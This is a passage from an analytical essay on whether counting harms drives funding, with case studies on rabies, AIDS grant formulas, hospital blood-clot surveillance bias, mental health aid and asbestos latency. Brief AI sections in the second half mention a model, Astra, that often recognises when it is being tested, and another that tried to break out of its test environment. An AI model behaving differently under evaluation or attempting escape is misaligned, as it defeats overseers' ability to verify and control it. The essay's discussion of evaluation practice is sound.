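The most direct response to rabies came from Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. In 2018, its board decided to fund rabies vaccine for people who had been bitten (Washington State University, *New joint commitment of GAVI and WSU to eliminate human suffering*, 2018). Gavi paused the programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, then announced in June 2024 that more than 50 countries could apply (Gavi, 2024).

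Gavi's board made the decision in 2018, three years after Hampson's estimate, but the new number doesn't explain the timing. Researchers had already published a similar estimate, of 55,000 deaths a year in Africa and Asia, in 2005. A fund that chooses between vaccines presumably needs to know how many deaths each could prevent, so the estimates may have been a precondition for the decision.

The estimates are also hard to separate from advocacy, because the same people often did both. Bernadette Abela-Ridder led a team in WHO's department for neglected tropical diseases, co-wrote the 2017 paper on the cycle of neglect, and publicly welcomed Gavi's decision. Abela-Ridder expected the decision to save lives and give vaccine makers steady demand, at a time when the supply of WHO-approved vaccine was in a poor state. As with snakebite, worries about supply were part of the case for acting.

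Rabies vaccine now competes for a smaller budget. The Center for Global Development describes a funding shortfall at Gavi amid wide cuts to health aid, and recommends protecting core vaccines in the poorest countries. In June 2026, WHO, UNICEF and Gavi invited countries to a webinar on including rabies in their applications for the new funding period. In the invitation, published by TechNet-21, a network for immunisation staff, they argued that demand for the vaccine is often modest and that countries can add it alongside other priorities. The organisers evidently saw a need to argue that adding the vaccine is feasible, even with a widely cited death toll of 59,000.

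African governments also have a plan to tackle rabies in dogs. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Pan-African Strategy for the Elimination of Rabies in Africa* (2026) covers the years to 2030 and estimates the cost of mass dog vaccination country by country, but no complete count of rabies deaths was available for it. Engida, Molla and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Health and economic burden of canine rabies in Chilga district* that Ethiopia's rabies burden is still poorly understood because the country lacks reliable surveillance.

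India has made more progress. Thangaraj, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Estimates of the burden of human rabies deaths and animal bites*, surveyed 78,807 households and used a chain of probabilities like Cleaveland's. They estimated 5,726 rabies deaths a year (range 3,967 to 7,350) and concluded that deaths had fallen substantially over two decades. Better data could explain some of the difference from the older figure of about 20,000, but a real fall is plausible because treatment is now common. Two-thirds of the dog-bite victims surveyed had received at least three doses of vaccine, although a fifth had received none.

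If so, India cut its rabies deaths while its official records showed only a few hundred a year. But officials also had much higher unofficial estimates, such as WHO's 2002 figure of 30,000. This suggests that a low official count doesn't always lead to inaction, though it's unclear how much the unofficial estimates helped.

Even widespread treatment does not prevent every rabies death. The southern Indian state of Kerala treats almost a million people a year for free and has one of the country's highest rates of completed vaccination, yet it reported 33 rabies deaths in 2025, according to the University of Glasgow's *Vaccinating dogs, not people, holds key to ending rabies deaths in Kerala*. Officials there know about the problem and pay for treatment, but the research argues that they need to vaccinate more dogs.

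In the places that have done best against rabies, control efforts and better data seem to have reinforced each other. Taylor and colleagues observe that routine surveillance generally improves only after a control programme starts, because the people running it need data to judge whether it is working. Latin American countries built a shared rabies database in the 1970s as part of a campaign their governments coordinated. By 2015 the Americas were spending about 11 cents per person a year on dog vaccination, compared with less than 2 cents in most other poor countries with the disease, and had fewer than 200 human deaths a year.

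A more recent study, *Dog Bites in Humans and Estimating Human Rabies Mortality* (Dhand, Gyeltshen and colleagues, 2011), applied Cleaveland's method to the two areas of southern Bhutan where rabies was endemic. It estimated 4.67 deaths per 100,000 people a year, not far above the reported 3.14. Taylor and colleagues suggest that reporting was good because Bhutan offers free medical care and people can reach hospitals more easily. In September, WHO (2026) confirmed that Bhutan had eliminated dog-transmitted rabies as a public health problem, the first country in its South-East Asia Region to do so. An accurate count may have helped, but the health services that recorded the deaths could also treat people who had been bitten.

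## AIDS grants and hospital blood clots: when money follows reported cases

Researchers can't easily show that governments neglected rabies and snakebite because death counts were low. American AIDS grants are a clearer case, because Congress wrote the link between counts and money into law. Under the Ryan White CARE Act of 1990, the federal government divided much of its money for AIDS care by a formula based mainly on how many AIDS cases each place had reported. A place that reported fewer cases got a smaller share, whatever the reason.

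Title I of the Act sent grants to the metropolitan areas with the most cases, and Title II sent grants to states. An area qualified for Title I if it had reported more than 2,000 AIDS cases since 1981, or if its reported cases exceeded 0.25% of its population, according to *Ryan White CARE Act of 1990* (1995), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Its grant depended on its cumulative cases, and areas with many cases per head received more. Title II grants depended on the cases reported in the two most recent fiscal years, and states with low incomes received somewhat more.

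The grants also paid for the care of people with HIV who had not yet developed AIDS, but the formula did not count them. GAO's *HIV/AIDS* (2006) explains that Congress chose AIDS cases because most places tracked AIDS but not HIV when the programme began. The formula therefore required cases to be measurable, although nobody seems to have intended this as a judgement about who needed care.

### Two cities with the same need

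Suppose two cities, Ashford and Milton, each have a million residents and 4,000 people living with HIV, of whom 1,500 have AIDS. The epidemic reached Ashford early, and 3,000 people with AIDS have died there, compared with 700 in Milton. Ashford has therefore reported 4,500 AIDS cases since 1981, and Milton 2,200. If the formula pays $1,000 for each reported case, Ashford gets $4.5 million and Milton gets $2.2 million, though they have the same number of patients to treat. The formula's increase for cases per head would widen the gap.

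Now suppose more of Milton's infections are recent, so only 1,000 of its 4,000 patients have AIDS. Its cumulative count falls to 1,700, too low to qualify, so it gets nothing from Title I. Milton's patients would need less treatment for now, but they would still need some.

The real formula did favour places like Ashford. By the end of 1993, two-thirds of the people in the cumulative count had died. GAO found that the 18 areas that joined the programme in its first two years received about $1,500 per case in 1994, while the 16 that joined later received about $1,000. But counting the dead distorted the caseloads less than in the example. Jersey City's share of the national caseload was about 16% higher than it would have been under an estimate of living patients, and the share for Riverside and San Bernardino in California was about 18% lower.

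GAO rejected simply subtracting reported deaths because some places recorded deaths more fully than others, so those with poor records would have received more than their share of the money. Experts also worried that places would delay or skip reporting deaths. GAO instead proposed applying national survival rates to each of the past ten years of reported cases. It counted 88% of the cases from the latest year, 57% from the year before, 37% from the year before that, and so on down to 6%. A city that had reported 100 cases every year would count as having 258 living patients, however well it recorded deaths.

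Congress switched to an estimate of this kind in 1996, but better treatment soon made it less accurate. *Ryan White CARE Act* (Crosse, 2006), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, notes that the estimate left out anyone whose case had been reported more than ten years earlier. By 2004, 28% of people were still alive ten years after their case was reported, so the formula was missing a growing number of survivors. Congress had also limited how fast a grant could fall, which mostly helped San Francisco. Part of the city's 2004 grant still depended on people who had died by 1995, and it received $2,241 per estimated living patient, compared with $1,221 in areas that didn't need the protection.

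Missing 3% of its cases could also cost a city near a cutoff almost two-thirds of its grant. In 2004 a separate grant for smaller cities set aside $5 million for those with 1,000 to 1,999 AIDS cases in the past five years, and another $5 million for those with 500 to 999. Only four cities shared the first $5 million, so they received $1,052 per case, while the 25 that shared the second received $313. Columbia, South Carolina, had 972 cases, worth about $304,000. With 28 more, it would have moved into the higher group, and its cases would have been worth about $869,000.

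But much of the unfairness came from counting some cases twice, which complete data would not have fixed. Cases in a Title I area counted towards that area's grant and again towards the state's Title II grant. In 1994, states without such an area received about $1,100 per case, while states where most patients lived in one received about $2,200. GAO attributed about half of the variation between states to this double counting.

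### Patients outside the official definition

The official definition of AIDS also excluded some people who were already seriously ill. Before 1993, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted people with HIV as AIDS cases only if they had developed certain conditions. In January 1993 it added four more:

- severe damage to the immune system, which it defined as fewer than 200 CD4 cells (a type of white blood cell) per microlitre of blood, or CD4 cells making up less than 14% of all lymphocytes
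- tuberculosis of the lungs
- recurrent pneumonia
- invasive cervical cancer

As CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* reports, the number of recorded cases more than doubled in a year:

| | Cases reported in 1992 | Cases reported in 1993 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6,571 | 16,514 | 151% |
| Men | 42,445 | 86,986 | 105% |
| Total | 49,016 | 103,500 | 111% |

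The new conditions accounted for 55,432 of the 1993 cases, and reports based on the old ones fell by 2%. Of the newly eligible patients, 91% qualified only because of their immune cell counts. Cervical cancer added 151 cases.

The old definition seems to have missed a larger share of women than of men, but men still made up 83% of the people who qualified under the new conditions. Women's share of all reported cases rose from 13% to 16%. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the new definition, because cases among women had already been growing faster than cases among men. The three added illnesses helped more in counting other groups that the old definition had covered poorly. Of the people who qualified through one of these illnesses, 63% were Black and 48% were heterosexuals who injected drugs.

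Doctors had diagnosed 56% of the 1993 cases in earlier years, so the doubling did not mean that twice as many people had fallen ill. CDC expected the effect on case counts to fade as health departments worked through this backlog. It later reported 63,101 cases for the first nine months of 1994, down from 88,075 in the same months of 1993 but still well above the 36,333 of 1992. Anyone who read the yearly totals without knowing about the definition would have thought the epidemic had grown sharply and then shrunk.

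The new definition did not automatically increase total funding, either. A formula divides whatever sum Congress provides, so if every state's count had doubled, no state's share would have changed. But the counts rose unevenly. Cases that qualified under the new conditions made up 35% of the 1993 reports in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado. State grants depended on the two most recent years of reports, so states that adopted the new definition quickly probably gained at the expense of slower ones.

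### Counting HIV by name or by code

Even the wider definition left out most people with HIV. CDC estimated that between 1.04 and 1.19 million Americans were living with the virus at the end of 2003, and only about 415,000 had AIDS a year later. Some places also complained that the formula penalised good care, because patients treated early enough to prevent AIDS never entered the count.

In 2000 Congress required the government to add HIV cases to the formula by fiscal year 2007 and asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the data were ready. *HIV Reporting Data and Title I and II Formulas* (2004), a chapter of the institute's report *Measuring What Matters*, concluded that they were not. It identified differences in how completely states counted their cases as a bigger problem than the undercounting itself. If every state missed 30% of its cases, their shares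 of the money might not change. But if two states each had 10,000 patients, and one recorded 9,000 while the other recorded 5,000, the first would get 64% of the money divided between them.

States did differ in how they tested for and reported HIV, in ways that had little to do with how many people had it. Minnesota and Colorado had collected HIV reports since the mid-1980s, while California had only recently started and still had a backlog. States were likely to find more cases if they tested more pregnant women and prisoners, and to report fewer if they used more anonymous testing, because clinics can't report patients whose names they don't know.

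The most contentious difference was whether states reported patients by name. In October 2003, every state did so for AIDS, and 34 did so for HIV. Another 15 states and territories used some form of code for HIV, and only two of them used the same code. CDC left the coded cases out of its national database because it couldn't tell when two states had reported the same person. If the formula relied on that database, a state that used codes would appear to have no HIV cases except those that had progressed to AIDS.

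Estimates of how well codes worked varied widely. CDC found that Maryland's coded system captured about half of cases and Texas's captured 26%. Another study put Maryland's figure at 88%, and a trial in San Francisco captured 87% to 89%. The Institute of Medicine did not think names were clearly better for dividing money, and it noted that some states had adopted codes only after substantial political debate. It recommended that CDC accept both named and coded reports and look into estimating cases from surveys and statistical models. It wanted the government to keep using AIDS cases for at least four more years, until the data improved. It also noted that Congress had authorised money to help states set up HIV reporting but had never provided it.

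In 2006 GAO estimated how using HIV counts would have changed the 2004 grants. Crosse reported that up to 13% of the money would have moved between grantees, or up to 24% without the rules that protected existing grants. The South and Midwest would generally have gained. Part of this shift may have been the correction that supporters of HIV counts wanted, since the Institute of Medicine had found signs that new infections were somewhat more common in the Southeast. But the places that would have gained also tended to have the oldest HIV reporting systems. As places with newer systems recorded more of their existing cases, some of the money would have moved back to them.

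Congress made the change anyway. GAO later explained that a 2006 law required the formula to use HIV cases reported by name, though states could use coded counts through fiscal year 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Ryan White HIV/AIDS Program* (2011), a 2009 law extended the transition for states whose name-based systems were not fully mature.

The prospect of losing money may have persuaded some states to change their systems. Illinois and Maine began reporting HIV by name in January 2006, before the law passed but close to the 2007 deadline. CDC had also recommended name-based reporting the previous summer, so money may not have been the main reason. Still, tying funding to reported cases gives officials a motive to improve the count, and governments that undercount rabies and snakebite deaths often lack that motive.

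### Hospitals that looked harder for blood clots

The effect reverses when a reported case counts against whoever reports it. After surgery, some patients develop venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein that can travel to the lungs and kill. Patient Safety Indicator 12, an American government measure, compares hospitals by the rate at which surgical patients develop these clots, adjusted for how sick the patients were. A low rate is meant to indicate safe care, but some clots cause no symptoms, and doctors usually need a scan to confirm one.

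Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients, and 20 patients at each develop a clot. Each hospital finds the five clots that cause obvious symptoms. The first hospital scans widely and also finds ten of its 15 silent clots, while the second scans rarely and finds one. The first therefore reports 15 clots and the second reports six, so the first looks two and a half times as dangerous even though its patients were no more likely to develop a clot.

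Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested whether this happens in practice in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*. The sample covered 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals, with clots and scans taken from Medicare claims for 2009 and 2010 (HealthDay, *Surveillance Bias Noted in VTE Measurement*). Hospitals that scanned more patients recorded more clots. Hospitals with higher overall quality scores were better at giving patients preventive treatment, yet had higher clot rates even after adjustment for risk.

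The link between scans and clots is weak evidence by itself, because doctors scan patients who seem to have a clot, so a hospital with more clots will order more scans. The result for prevention is stronger evidence. Preventive treatment should lower the clot rate, so if hospitals that give more of it record more clots, something else must be raising their numbers. More thorough searching is a plausible explanation, though good hospitals might also attract harder cases that the risk adjustment didn't fully account for.

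Other researchers raised a related objection to the finding, which relied on administrative records both to identify clots and to adjust for risk. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014) describes this objection and retests the finding with clinical data from 208 hospitals. Better records could show whether the careful hospitals had sicker patients, but they could not reveal silent clots that nobody had scanned for.

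Bilimoria and colleagues concluded that the bias limits the measure's usefulness to hospitals trying to improve and to patients choosing between them. According to the 2014 study, hospitals' clot rates were still publicly reported and used in pay-for-performance programmes. The Hospitalist's *Imperfect metrics are a potential problem*, a commentary on the 2013 study, says such measures can help a hospital spot its own problems but have real limitations when they affect rankings and payment. That distinction is reasonable, because a hospital's own staff know whether they have started scanning more, while a patient comparing two published rates does not.

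### Whether careful AI testing looks worse

Counting reported cases can thus distort decisions. Harm that nobody reports goes unfunded when reports bring in money, and the organisations that search most carefully for harm are penalised when reports bring blame.

An AI developer that tests its models harder and publishes more of the results could face the second problem, though this is a conjecture based on the hospital case. OpenAI, for example, published how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. A competitor that never looked for this would have no such figure to publish, and a customer comparing the two companies' documents might wrongly conclude that the competitor's model was more trustworthy.

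Formal rules could add to the penalty for searching thoroughly. OpenAI's safeguard requirement for deception and California's incident reports both cover only what a developer has discovered, so a developer that searches less thoroughly could have fewer safeguards to put in place and fewer incidents to report.

The effect may be weaker for AI companies than for hospitals. The clot measure gives every hospital one comparable number, while AI companies run different tests and describe them differently, so they are harder to rank. California will publish its incident figures without naming companies. Some customers may also take a long list of problems as a sign that a developer is competent and honest. The conjecture would be more convincing if developers that disclosed more problems lost more customers or faced stricter demands than developers that had similar models but tested them less.

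## Mental illness was counted and still poorly funded

Congress had already decided to pay for AIDS care when it tied AIDS grants to case reports. Mental illness is a harder test of whether measurement brings funding, because there was no such commitment when its burden was measured. By 1997 the first Global Burden of Disease study had ranked depression fourth among the world's causes of lost healthy life. If a lack of measurement had been causing the neglect, funding should then have risen a lot, but it rose very little. This is the main evidence against the claim that harms are underfunded because they haven't been measured.

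### Aid for mental health

*Donor Financing of Global Mental Health, 1995—2015* (Charlson, Dieleman and colleagues, 2017) compared the aid that poorer countries received for each disease with the burden that disease caused there. Mental health accounted for 6.5% of DALYs but only 0.4% of health aid in 2015, or $132 million. In 2013 donors gave 85 cents for each DALY lost to mental and substance use disorders, compared with $144 for HIV/AIDS and between $32 and $48 for tuberculosis, malaria, and the health of mothers and newborns.

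Aid for mental health did grow after the burden figures came out, rising about sevenfold in 20 years from $18 million in 1995. But over the same period, aid for HIV rose about 18-fold, to $11 billion, and aid for malaria about 40-fold, to $2.3 billion. The new figures may have helped mental health a little, but donors were mostly responding to something else.

The aid totals are rough because Charlson and colleagues found mental health projects mainly by searching titles and descriptions for keywords, which misses money that reaches patients through general clinics. Iemmi (2022), in *Tracking development assistance for mental health*, considers such estimates inaccurate. But the true total would have to be about 16 times the estimate for mental health's share of aid to match its share of the burden.

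The share had hardly changed by 2019, when it was 0.39%, according to figures in Devex's *Which bilateral donors are supporting mental health?* A count that seems broader, in *Global mental health and psychosocial support programming*, puts the aid at just over $200 million in 2021, down $100 million from 2018. A large rise since then is unlikely, because total health aid fell by 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). Yet mental ill-health accounts for one in ten disability-adjusted life years worldwide, according to United for Global Mental Health's *Increase Improve and Integrate* (2024).

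Governments spend somewhat more of their own money on mental health, with the median country devoting 2.1% of its public health spending to it in 2024. According to the same review of psychosocial programmes, 63% of WHO's member states now report having a mental health policy or plan, but fewer than a fifth of those have fully allocated the money and staff it needs. So mental illness has received official attention, perhaps partly because of the burden figures, but not much funding.

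Donors also give little for chronic diseases that are much easier to count than mental illness. Researchers at LMU Munich used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 by disease. The Global Surgery Foundation's *Non-communicable diseases receive just 2.5% of health aid* summarises the results. Cardiovascular disease caused 17% of the world's disease burden and received less than 1% of the aid, while HIV and other sexually transmitted infections caused 6% and received 34%. Difficulty in counting deaths is unlikely to explain the low funding for heart disease. In LMU's *Transparency for global health aid*, the researchers don't regard the imbalance as proof of misallocation, since costs and the state of local health systems also matter.

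Data on disease burden seem to matter more once donors have chosen a disease. *Association between Development Assistance for Health and Disease Burden* found that between 2005 and 2017, aid for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria generally went to the countries with more of each disease. The Central African Republic was one exception. Its burden from HIV and other sexually transmitted infections was at the 90th percentile among the least developed countries, but its aid per person for them was only at the 52nd. Still, burden data may help donors decide where to send HIV money without leading them to fund treatment for depression.

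### Research budgets in the United States

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. In 1999 Gross, Anderson and Powe compared its 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of their burden. The number of new cases and the number of people living with a disease were unrelated to spending, and deaths and years of life lost predicted it weakly. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) were the best predictor, explaining 39% of the variation.

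AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia looked generously funded on several measures, but for some other diseases the result depended on the measure. Depression, for example, looked well funded relative to the deaths it causes but poorly funded relative to its disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

In 1998 the Institute of Medicine urged the NIH to give more weight to disease burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with 2006 budgets to see whether anything had changed. DALYs explained 33% of the variation in funding, slightly less than before. On average, a disease with twice the burden received 37% more money. The last column here compares each budget with that trend, not with a proportional share, so a negative number means a disease received less money than other diseases' budgets would predict.

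| Condition | DALYs in North America (thousands) | NIH funding in 2006 ($ million) | Above or below trend ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 583 | 2,902 | +2,474 |
| Diabetes | 1,473 | 1,038 | +390 |
| Breast cancer | 684 | 718 | +258 |
| Schizophrenia | 522 | 364 | −44 |
| Lung cancer | 1,384 | 266 | −364 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1,647 | 67 | −613 |
| Injuries | 4,484 | 355 | −691 |
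| Depression | 4,564 | 335 | −719 |

Depression had the largest burden of the 29 conditions and the largest funding shortfall. The shortfall was only $178 million in 1996, but the two studies used different burden data, so the true change is uncertain. Funding for injuries and lung cancer, which are much easier to count than depression, also fell far below the trend. Funding for schizophrenia, which is harder to count, was close to the trend.

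In more recent figures, research funding for mental illness is closer to its share of disease burden. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) covers 46 diseases. Its mental health group, which includes depression, autism, eating disorders and addiction, caused 14% of the burden from those diseases in 2019 and received 13% of the money. Depression alone caused 3.5% and received 2.4%. Part of the improvement comes from newer estimates of depression's burden, which are much lower than those Gillum and colleagues used. "Poorly funded" therefore fairly describes aid for mental health, but not American mental health research as a whole.

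Ballreich and colleagues also found that burden explained 29% of the variation in 2019 funding, while 2008 funding explained 88%. Burden could still have shaped the earlier budgets, so a better test is to compare changes in burden with changes in funding. The correlation between them was only 0.08. HIV's share of the national burden fell by 40% between 2008 and 2019, yet HIV still received 7.7% of the NIH's money while accounting for 0.4% of the burden.

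### Research output worldwide

The same inertia appears in what scientists publish. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, used a language model to match research articles from 1999 to 2021 with 16 categories of disease, producing 8.6 million links. They then scored how far each year's research departed from the burden of disease:

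divergence = sum over all diseases of (burden share × ln(burden share ÷ research share))

A score of zero means that each disease's share of articles equals its share of the burden. Suppose there are only two diseases. Infections cause 60% of the burden and get 30% of the articles, while heart disease causes 40% and gets 70%. The score is 0.19. If infections then fall to 40% of the burden and heart disease rises to 60%, the score drops to 0.02, even though the split of articles hasn't changed.

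Something like this happened. The score fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. When Schmallenbach and colleagues held research at its 1999 pattern and let only the burden change, the score fell by almost as much. When they held the burden fixed and let research change, the score didn't fall. Allowing research ten years to respond made no difference. Infectious diseases had declined, which brought the burden closer to what scientists were already studying, while the mismatch for chronic diseases grew.

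COVID-19 was the exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years. So research can shift quickly when a harm is sudden and frightening, but slow harms are less likely to get that response, even when they are well measured.

The study provides less evidence about mental illness specifically. It counts articles rather than funding, and it finds them through the disease branch of PubMed's subject index, but most mental disorders are in another branch.

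### What the correlations leave open

All the diseases in these studies already had burden figures, so the studies can't show what happens to a disease without one. They can show that having a figure doesn't guarantee proportional funding. A disease might still need a figure to get attention, as may have been the case for snakebite and rabies.

Funding can also affect burden. If research produces a good treatment, the burden falls, and a disease that keeps its old budget looks overfunded. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, suggest this may explain breast cancer's large budget. Funding can also raise the measured burden, because some of the money pays for surveys and better diagnosis that find more patients. The first effect weakens the correlation between funding and burden and the second strengthens it, so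 the correlation alone can't show how much officials consider the burden figures.

Its size also depends on how the data are analyzed. Carter and Gevorkian found that, on average across the years they studied, DALYs explained only about 13% of the variation in NIH funding, and almost none when they included HIV. The earlier teams had used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases such as AIDS. NIH's accounts add further uncertainty, because more than half of the agency's spending goes to basic science that is hard to assign to any disease, and in 2006 it could count one grant under several diseases.

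A perfect match between research funding and disease burden wouldn't be ideal anyway, because, as Gillum and colleagues point out, a disease may need less research if good remedies already exist, as with smoking and lung cancer. The aid figures are better evidence against the claim because they cover a period in which mental illness acquired comparable burden figures, and the gap is so large.

### Stigma, advocacy and doubts about treatment

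Stigma is one plausible explanation. Charlson and colleagues cite the view that governments still see mental illness as a problem for individuals and families, and that many poorer countries see treatment as an unaffordable luxury. Gillum and colleagues noticed that the NIH tended to underfund conditions linked to mental health or substance use, including depression, alcoholism and the lung diseases caused by smoking. But AIDS was heavily stigmatised too, and no disease in the table did better. Stigma may lower funding, but a powerful lobby or fear among people who don't yet have the disease may outweigh it.

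Stigma also affects the count of mental illness, which could partly support the claim that harms are neglected when they are hard to measure. *Assessing Development Assistance for Mental Health in Developing Countries* argues that burden figures probably understate mental illness because it is hard to diagnose and report. That is plausible, but the figure donors had already justified far more money than they gave, so a higher one seems unlikely to have changed their minds.

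To test whether advocacy explained NIH funding, Gillum and colleagues added up the revenue of large charities for each disease. Charity revenue helped predict funding, and together with DALYs it explained 41% of the variation. Accounting for it cut the shortfall for injuries from $691 million to $123 million, but cut depression's only from $719 million to $689 million. By this measure, weak advocacy explains much of the neglect of injury research but very little of the neglect of depression research. Charity revenue is a crude stand-in for lobbying, though, and the result covers only the United States. Abroad, mental health received 0.5% of philanthropic health aid, the smallest share of any health condition, according to *Philanthropy for global mental health 2000–2015* (Iemmi, 2020).

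Donors might also have doubted that treatment works or is affordable in poor countries, though this doubt was more reasonable in 1995 than it is now. By 2016 researchers had estimated that a package of care for the main mental disorders would cost $3 to $4 per person per year in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. They had also estimated that expanding treatment for depression and anxiety would return $3.30 to $5.70 for each dollar spent, counting the value of better health. Mental health's share of aid was no higher in 2019 than in 2016. A shortage of staff may be a more lasting obstacle. About half the world's people live in countries with at most one psychiatrist for every 200,000 residents, and training therapists takes donors much longer than shipping pills.

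### Measuring the problem and measuring the remedy

The claim could still be partly right if donors gave little because they couldn't measure whether a programme helped people with depression, even though they knew how many people had it. A health ministry can count the people taking HIV drugs and test their blood for the virus. Depression has no blood test, and many people recover without treatment. Suppose a programme treats 1,000 people and 650 recover within six months, but 500 would have recovered anyway. The programme helped 150 people, but its managers can learn this only by following a similar group who weren't treated.

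The same distinction applies to AI. OpenAI could measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break out of its test environment, but the company can't be sure how much of Astra's improvement is real, because Astra often recognises tests.

This explanation does not account well for why mental illness gets so little money. If it were right, funders would favour diseases with outcomes that are easy to check. Doctors can easily record blood pressure and deaths from heart disease, yet heart disease gets less than 1% of health aid. Researchers judge dementia treatments largely by tests of memory and daily functioning, which are about as hard to interpret as questionnaires about mood. Yet NIH spending on dementia rose by 352% after inflation between 2008 and 2019, while dementia's share of the disease burden stayed at 1.8%. Carter and Gevorkian attribute the increase to a deliberate political decision,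 and note that some researchers added a mention of Alzheimer's to barely related grant proposals to get some of the money.

Dementia is an imperfect counterexample because the NIH funds research into remedies, while aid donors fund their delivery and have more reason to want proof of results. Difficulty in checking results may therefore explain part of the gap between HIV and depression in aid budgets. A fairer test would compare mental health programmes to see whether donors give more to those that can show how many patients recovered because of them.

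## Asbestos, lead and the slow harms of AI

Donors who gave little for depression could at least look up how many people had it. When a harm is slow, officials may have to decide when there are almost no cases to count. Latency, the time between an exposure and the harm it causes, can last decades, and during that time even a perfect count of the victims will be low.

Asbestos is a well-documented example of a slow harm. People who inhale its fibres may develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that kills most patients within a year of diagnosis. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, which covers an asbestos mine in Western Australia, found an average of 35.4 years between exposure and diagnosis, with a range from just under 13 years to 58. The average was bound to rise, because former workers were still falling ill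 more than 40 years after the mine closed.

Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, report 153 British deaths from mesothelioma in 1968, the first year with records they consider complete. They also estimate that British asbestos exposure peaked in 1967. An official who checked the figures just after that peak would therefore have seen 153 annual deaths from a disease that was killing about 2,500 people a year in the 2010s, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

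The mesothelioma count was low in 1968 because most of the people whom asbestos would kill had not fallen ill yet. Hodgson's model implies that doctors were already diagnosing about 90% of cases that year, so poor reporting doesn't explain the low count, though it does explain Tanzania's low rabies count.

### How the risk grows with time

Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, worked out how the danger builds up. They studied 17,800 insulation workers in North America between 1967 and 1979, 236 of whom died of mesothelioma by the age of 80. Men who had started the job young and men who had started it later had the same death rate after the same number of years. What mattered was the time since a man's first exposure, and his age made little or no difference. For men who started between 1922 and 1946, the deaths fitted a simple formula:

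annual death rate = b × t^3.2

Here t is the number of years since first exposure, and b depends on the amount and type of asbestos. For these men b was 0.0000000437. Doubling b doubles the death rate, but doubling t multiplies it by about nine.

Applied to men who start work at 20, the formula gives these rates:

| Years since first exposure | Age | Mesothelioma deaths a year per 10,000 men still alive |
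|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 6 |
| 30 | 50 | 23 |
| 40 | 60 | 58 |
| 50 | 70 | 119 |

After allowing for other causes of death, Peto and colleagues calculated that about 15% of such men would die of mesothelioma before 80, or 1,500 in a group of 10,000. Only about 30 of those deaths would occur in the first two decades, and even that is probably too many, because the formula seems to overstate the risk in the first 15 years. A company doctor who carefully followed this workforce for 20 years would have missed about 98% of the deaths.

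Any power between 2.5 and 4 fitted the data adequately, which would put the lifetime risk between 12% and 19%. The age at which a man starts work matters much more. Men first exposed to the same conditions at 50 would have a lifetime risk below 1%, because most would die of something else first.

### A forecast that was too high

In *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, Peto, Matthews and colleagues (1995) tried to predict the whole national epidemic. Instead of using the power formula, they assumed that the death rate rises with age along a curve of the same shape in every generation, and that the curve's height depends on that generation's exposure to asbestos. For example, men born between 1953 and 1958 had 48% of the risk of men born ten years earlier. The older group had a predicted lifetime risk of 1.3%, so the younger group's was 0.48 × 1.3%, or about 0.6%.

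Combining all the generations, the researchers forecast a peak of 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year around 2020. They also considered an extreme case in which better diagnosis had raised recorded cases by 20% every five years but had now stopped doing so. Deaths would then peak at 1,300 around 2010. When a member of Parliament asked about the forecast that April, the minister gave the full range of 1,300 to 3,300 and compared it with 861 deaths in 1991, as Hansard (1995) records. Even the lowest figure was about 50% higher than the 1991 total.

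Male deaths averaged 2,091 a year between 2011 and 2020 and had fallen to 1,771 by 2024. The main forecast was therefore about 30% to 60% too high, and the alternative was more than a third too low.

The main forecast failed because it assumed that death rates would rise with age in later generations as they had in earlier ones. From the 1990s, they rose more slowly than forecast. A likely reason is that exposure fell rapidly in the 1970s, so men born in the 1940s worked with asbestos when they were young but encountered much less of it in middle age.

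Hodgson and colleagues replaced the fixed curve with an estimate of the population's exposure in each year, and let the risk rise with a power of the time since exposure. The best-fitting power was 2.6. They predicted a peak of about 1,860 male deaths a year around 2013, which was 11% below the average for the decade. Their forecast was much closer than the 1995 one, although they had ten more years of data on deaths.

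The researchers also tried a second version of their model, which assumed that the lungs slowly clear asbestos, halving the amount every 15 years. With a power of 4.1, it fitted past deaths as well as the first version did, but it predicted an earlier and higher peak. To choose between them, the researchers compared the exposure each version implied with records of asbestos imports, and mildly preferred the version without clearance. The version with clearance would have come somewhat closer to the real number of deaths. Still, the import records at least gave them a way to check their assumptions.

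Researchers have since measured the asbestos in people's lungs to help predict deaths further ahead. Among people born between 1945 and 1965, the amount fell from one generation to the next, closely matching the fall in mesothelioma deaths before age 50. It kept falling in people born later, who are still too young for their death rates to be informative. The Health and Safety Executive takes this as extra assurance that deaths will keep falling after 2030.

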